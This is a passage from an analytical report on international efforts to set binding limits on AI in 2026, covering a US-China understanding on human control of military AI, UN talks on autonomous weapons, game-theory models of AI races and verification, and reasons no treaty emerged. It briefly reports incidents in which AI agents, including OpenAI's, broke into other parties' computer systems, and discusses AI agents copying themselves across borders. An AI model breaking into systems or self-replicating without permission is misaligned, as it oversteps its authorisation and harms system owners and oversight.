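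These versions would have very different effects. If a person must be involved in every military decision, a ship's defences would not be allowed to fire at an incoming missile on their own. If the rule covers only major operations, a general could approve an offensive and let software choose thousands of individual targets. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima, because an officer who approves whatever the computer recommends would still count as involved.

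No written version of this understanding is publicly known. News reports relied on Bessent's interview and did not quote a Chinese official confirming his account. Frudd (2026) wrote in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that the White House had not answered a request for more detail by publication. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", which supports Bessent's account but adds little to it.

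Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration in Shenzhen reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Trump and Xi may have run out of time to draft something similar on AI, or disagreed about the wording. Bessent leads American relations with China, so his account deserves some weight, but without a text nobody outside the talks can tell what Xi thinks he accepted.

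Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said the United States had to stay ahead. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that his government had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips earlier that week, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

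### Military AI in larger groups

The United States and China have been less willing to accept limits alongside other countries. In February 2026, 35 states backed a declaration on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, but the United States and China did not. China's behaviour in 2024 suggests that the two governments may still make a similar promise to each other after such a refusal.

The United States also opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty covering weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Their experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026),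 Human Rights Watch asked governments to spend one year turning those elements into a binding protocol.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules on killer robots fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel objected, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The article did not name China among the opponents. The conference decides by consensus, so one objection would have been enough to block the rules. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate".

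Governments postponed a decision to 2028, but they also gave the experts those two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". The UN secretary-general had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026, however, and states have not promised to conclude one in 2028 either.

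The American positions in Shenzhen and Geneva are compatible if Bessent's rule covers only the start of a major operation. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes an autonomous weapon that a person activates and that then selects and attacks targets without further approval. That weapon could comply with Bessent's rule because a person would be involved in using it, but most governments in Geneva wanted to prohibit or restrict such weapons.

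### Whether small agreements lead to larger ones

Supporters of narrow talks think the two governments need practice before they can agree on anything difficult. Sullivan said of the Lima statement that "you need to start somewhere" and build from there. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The incident channel could also lead more directly to a red line. To decide when to warn each other, officials would have to agree on a description of the AI behaviour that alarms them both, and they could then forbid that behaviour as well as report it.

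The Cold War offers some support for this view. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, and in August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The hotline did not produce the treaty, however, since they had already been negotiating over tests for years. They left out underground tests largely because they could not agree on inspections, and banned the tests that each could detect from a distance. An equivalent in AI is much harder to find, because a company can train or copy a model without producing anything that another country can see.

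The opposing view is that a dialogue lets both governments look responsible while they keep racing. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes any restraint harder. Sullivan thinks Chinese officials "naturally" see American proposals for limits as a trap, and on the American side, Kratsios has been wary of where dialogue might lead.

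So far, the evidence fits the sceptical view slightly better. The promise on nuclear weapons led to no second written limit in two years, and the Trump administration returned to the subject only after a frightening new model appeared. But there is little sign that the talks have displaced a stronger agreement, because neither government was offering one. The incident channel would be worth having even if it never led to a red line.

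### A commitment that each could check

A written rule that forbids a specific act would show that the two governments can go further. For example, each could agree to bar its developers from letting an AI agent copy itself onto computers in the other country. The text would have to define copying, require companies to report a breach within a fixed time and allow the other government to ask for technical records. Each government could partly check compliance by having its own investigators examine affected computers on its territory. Neither would have to reveal how its companies train their models, which would remove one of Washington's main reasons for refusing inspections.

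For military AI, both governments could begin by publishing Bessent's rule in matching English and Chinese texts that specify which decisions need a person and what that person must be able to stop. The understanding would restrain very little if China confirmed only that humans should play some part, or if the United States limited the rule to starting a war.

The incident channel may provide an earlier test. The next time an American or Chinese AI agent breaks into systems in the other country, the affected government will know whether its rival warned it and how quickly. If it learned of the break-in from the press, it would have good reason to doubt that its rival would honour a stricter promise.

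## Why no binding agreement had emerged by late 2026

By early December 2026, no government is known to have proposed a treaty text that named a forbidden AI behaviour, although many had joined appeals that autumn for control of frontier AI. Governments could have started drafting a treaty without the United States or China. Possible explanations include US opposition, great-power competition, limits that are hard to define or verify, disputes over the forum and over access to the technology, the growth of voluntary and national rules, and a lack of time. Each explanation implies a different pattern of government behaviour since 2024.

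### Opposition from the leading power

In arguing against middle-power treaties, Anton Leicht comes closest to attributing the lack of a binding agreement entirely to American opposition. Campaigners made a similar argument about autonomous weapons after the Geneva talks of November 2026, when they accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

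If American opposition were the main reason for the lack of a binding agreement, governments would probably have made progress on limits while the US government was more receptive to them, then stalled when it objected to a particular draft. States that did not need US consent would probably have gone ahead on their own.

In the weapons talks, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules against machines killing without human control. KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States instead proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, and the others had to compromise.

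American opposition does not adequately explain the lack of a binding agreement on frontier AI. The Biden administration signed the Seoul plan for thresholds in May 2024, but governments had published none by the time it left office. Since then, states could act over American objections, as the UN General Assembly did when it appointed its AI panel by 117 votes to 2. The governments behind the Call for Control could have opened treaty talks among themselves, but instead asked UN members to explore creating an institution.

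American opposition therefore does not directly explain why willing states have no treaty, though it may explain why they saw little point in one. Many countries that joined the landmine treaty had mines to destroy, whereas most states worried about frontier AI have no frontier developer to restrain.

### The fear of holding back alone

Under the competition argument, even a government that fears AI will keep racing because it fears its rival more. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a unilateral US moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by the intensity of their rivalry. In this model, a country that pauses becomes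 less secure if its rival continues, even though its own AI is no worse than before.

In a table with invented numbers, a country that races alone gains 4 points of strategic advantage, and the country left behind loses 4. Racing also creates a shared risk of disaster, with an expected loss to each country of 2 points if one races and 3 if both do.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
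| **The US restrains itself** | US 0, China 0 | US −6, China 2 |
| **The US races** | US 2, China −6 | US −3, China −3 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 2 by racing and 0 by holding back too. If China races, the United States gets −3 by racing and −6 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both race and end up with −3 when they could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

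Verification can change the outcome. Suppose both countries agree to stop, and inspectors have some chance of catching a secret programme in time. If they catch one, the other country starts racing again and the cheat gets −3 instead of 2. With a 40% chance of detection, cheating is worth 0 on average, the same as complying. Any higher chance makes cheating worse than complying. Each country gains 3 points by moving from a mutual race to mutual restraint, so it should be willing to give up as many as 3 points for monitoring.

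*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reaches the same kind of condition with a much fuller model. An agreement can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the less time a country that cheats needs to overtake a rival that has stopped. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating when the pause began, but only 5.74 months if it started two years later. After 18.9 months, effective monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that period to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out the agreement from the start.

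Those dates depend on assumed payoffs and an illustrative scenario, so they are not forecasts. They suggest that an agreement could become unworkable even if neither government changed its mind. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not the risk that inspectors would learn a country's secrets, which is probably a more serious obstacle for Washington.

A government might also come to see the risk of disaster as higher. If the expected losses in the table tripled, racing alone would be worth −2, and a country would prefer to hold back as long as the other did. It would still race if it expected the other to race, because racing would then be worth −9 and holding back −10. The two countries would therefore need trust more than inspectors. If the expected losses were more than four times those in the table, each country would do better to hold back whatever the other did.

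Roussel and colleagues find the same three situations in their own model, plus a fourth in which the leading country pauses while the one behind keeps racing. In their model, a race is most likely when the two countries are almost level. They argue that a mutual pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Much of their evidence is expert statements and opinion polls, which may not reflect what presidents think.

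The evidence only partly fits the idea that the main obstacle is each government's fear of being the only one to hold back. If it were, both should be saying that they would accept a limit if the other could be shown to keep it, and arguing about inspections, but they are not publicly arguing about inspections. They should also have agreed first on limits under which neither side would lose an advantage. The sentence they agreed on nuclear weapons fits that pattern, but they have no similar agreement to stop terrorists using AI models to make biological weapons, though one would hardly weaken either country.

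Trump's stated reason for avoiding closer cooperation, that the United States is "leading by a lot", does not describe a prisoner's dilemma. If he expects to win a race that both countries enter, the American result in the bottom right corner rises from −3 to 1. He would then prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, and even perfect verification would not persuade him to stop. He would have to lose confidence in the American lead or become more worried about the risk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the same confidence makes Trump more willing to allow talks, but told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

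Competition explains a good deal about the positions of the two leading countries and their companies, but much less about those of Kenya or Norway, which are not competing to lead in AI.

### Limits that are hard to write and check

Some AI researchers doubt that anyone could write a useful red line. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) is based on interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited, held in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. The interviews were about automating AI research, and 20 of the 25 researchers named this as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

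Even so, they were split over whether to set red lines for it, while almost all favoured measures to increase transparency. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often without being asked about it directly. Participants had several objections to red lines:

- A forecaster described a specification problem: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent.
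- A researcher at a frontier company expected that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare".
- A former company researcher feared that limits set too early would hold back useful work, while limits set too late would be useless.

One problem is specifying what a treaty would ban. For example, it could ban any model scoring above 90% on a named test of AI research skills. Inspectors could check the score easily, but a model might do well on the test and badly at real research, or a developer might train a dangerous model to score 89%. Banning "autonomous self-improvement" would be closer to the real worry, but the parties would have to decide whether a program that speeds up other programs counts.

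The study provides limited evidence about an international ban. The sample was not random, and ten participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviewers also defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments, which is closer to a threshold than a prohibition.

Jackson and colleagues found a related difficulty in measuring risk. In the nuclear and aerospace industries, engineers estimate the chance of an accident by listing the ways a system can fail and assigning a probability to each. This method assumes they can identify most failures in advance, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI model. The EU's code tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but experts have not agreed on what that is.

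States would face the same trade-off when deciding how long a limit should last. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper from July, imagines a treaty between NATO members and China that caps the computing power used to train a model. The parties would need conditions for raising the cap, and Finke lists four things they would want from these conditions, in order of importance:

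1. Accuracy: they should show whether the danger has really fallen.
2. Sovereignty: a state should have a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
3. Verifiability: everyone should be able to tell whether the conditions have been met.
4. Precedent: similar conditions should have worked in earlier treaties.

The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but does not show that AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is better evidence but harder to judge.

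Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A state could leave with four months' notice because of extraordinary events, such as a country outside the treaty acquiring enough chips to compete. That might reassure a government afraid of being trapped, but its partners would have only four months to prepare. None of the earlier agreements in Finke's survey, from nuclear arms control to the Paris climate agreement, sets out criteria for ending it altogether.

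Vagueness was probably not the main cause. There is no sign that diplomats tried to define a forbidden behaviour and failed, and the clearest limits have not consistently advanced furthest. The United States and China did agree that humans should control the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, which is fairly easy to define. But no international text forbids AI systems from copying themselves without permission, which is also fairly easy to define. On autonomous weapons, an agreed list of elements did not produce binding rules, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained to the Los Angeles Times that states had now been talking for 14 years.

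Verification may also be easier than some of the interviewed researchers feared. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that independent auditors could check limits on frontier development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that frontier training needs huge data centres and chips from a few suppliers. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control. This advantage would shrink if developers learned to train models with less computing power or across many small sites. It is also more useful for verifying a cap on computing power than a ban on a behaviour, because measuring a training run does not reveal whether the model will copy itself.

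Vagueness is a good reason to begin with one or two narrow limits. It does not explain why governments have not begun at all.

### Who decides, and who gets the technology

Goldberg writes in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, an interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, that governments disagree about what makes AI dangerous, with particular disagreement between developed and developing countries. For a country with no frontier developer, the more immediate danger may be having no access to the technology or no say in the rules.

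They also disagree about whether the UN should lead. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the UN is the only top-level institution with universal membership, and that the rules should come from an inclusive process, according to The Irish Times.

If this were the main cause, governments would probably have proposed similar prohibitions in rival forums, or developing countries would have withheld support for a limit until they were promised technology. Neither appears to have happened, and the divided committee vote in November was not about a limit on AI. Smaller groups should also have been able to avoid the problem by choosing their own forum and members, but the governments that met in Paris did this and still prohibited nothing.

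The leaders of Kenya and South Africa also signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, which asks for both control and wider access to expertise. The dispute has probably slowed the UN, but it does not explain well why smaller groups have failed to act.

### Rules that make a treaty seem less urgent

Governments might also feel less need for a treaty because companies have published threshold policies and legislatures have passed laws. This seems to be more of an inference than a position anyone defends, though Kratsios came close to arguing it when he told the Security Council that the United States had already acted and saw no need for new global structures.

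If this explanation is right, we would expect the places with the strictest rules to be the least interested in an international agreement, and companies with threshold policies to resist binding rules. Yet the EU has the strictest law, and the president of its Commission signed the call for a new institution. Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for rules that apply to everyone. Finke suggests that companies develop their conditions for releasing models into ones that a treaty could use.

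There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that voluntary promises can give a reluctant government an excuse, although they did not cause its reluctance. Trump could cite the White House Accord a week after he had rejected global control, and OpenAI asked for national rules in September.

### Too little time

Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said after the weapons talks that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". The Global Call gave governments just over fifteen months to reach an agreement, whereas Belfield had written in 2024 that building institutions to govern frontier AI might take years or decades.

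That would have been enough time to negotiate the Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which states signed in December 1997, about fourteen months after Canada launched the process. But the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, took more than a decade to negotiate.

The Ottawa negotiators banned a familiar weapon, accepted the absence of the largest military powers and did not create an inspectorate. The chemical weapons negotiators wanted the great powers to join and had to agree on inspections of private chemical plants. An agreement that limits American and Chinese developers and checks their compliance would look much more like the chemical weapons treaty. A declaration by willing states against self-replicating AI could have been as quick as the Ottawa treaty.

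Lack of time alone explains very little, because negotiations had not started by late 2026. If it were the main cause, negotiators would have had an unfinished draft. However, a treaty with full verification could not have been ready by the end of 2026 even if governments had begun negotiating the day after the Global Call.

### How the explanations fit together

American opposition to binding limits and competition with China reinforce each other, but the opposition also comes from a wider distrust of international bodies. A president who fears losing a race has good reason to reject limits, but that fear does not explain why his government voted against a scientific panel that cannot limit anyone. That vote reflects the wider distrust, which would remain even if China fell far behind and the competitive reason weakened.

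Vague limits make competition worse because inspectors cannot detect violations of an undefined rule. Of the six explanations, the dispute over access depends least on the others, because developing countries would still want technology and a vote even if the United States and China trusted each other. Lack of time depends most on the others, since governments lost most of the available time by not starting work on an agreement.

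Rivalry, combined with American confidence in winning, best explains why the United States and China did not agree to binding red lines. The willing states probably did not propose a treaty without those two countries because it seemed to offer little in return for hard work on definitions. This second explanation is less certain, because governments rarely say why they did not propose something.

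The incidents of 2026 weaken the argument that vagueness prevented an agreement. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, negotiators had a concrete example and could have started with a ban on systems that enter other people's computers without permission. The incidents should also have raised governments' estimates of the risk, which makes restraint more attractive in the payoff table. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) suggested that rapid progress might become politically possible only in a crisis.

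The break-ins, if they amounted to a crisis, changed less than this would suggest. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But Trump again opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The break-ins are not known to have killed anyone, so they may have been too mild to test the idea properly.

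The joint calls from Finland, Norway and Paris weaken two other explanations. Leaders from several continents joined them, which makes the split between rich and poor countries look less absolute. Companies with their own threshold policies signed in Paris, which is evidence against the idea that such policies satisfy everyone. But the calls did not change the American position, and they came so late that even a fast process modelled on the landmine treaty would have finished well after the deadline.
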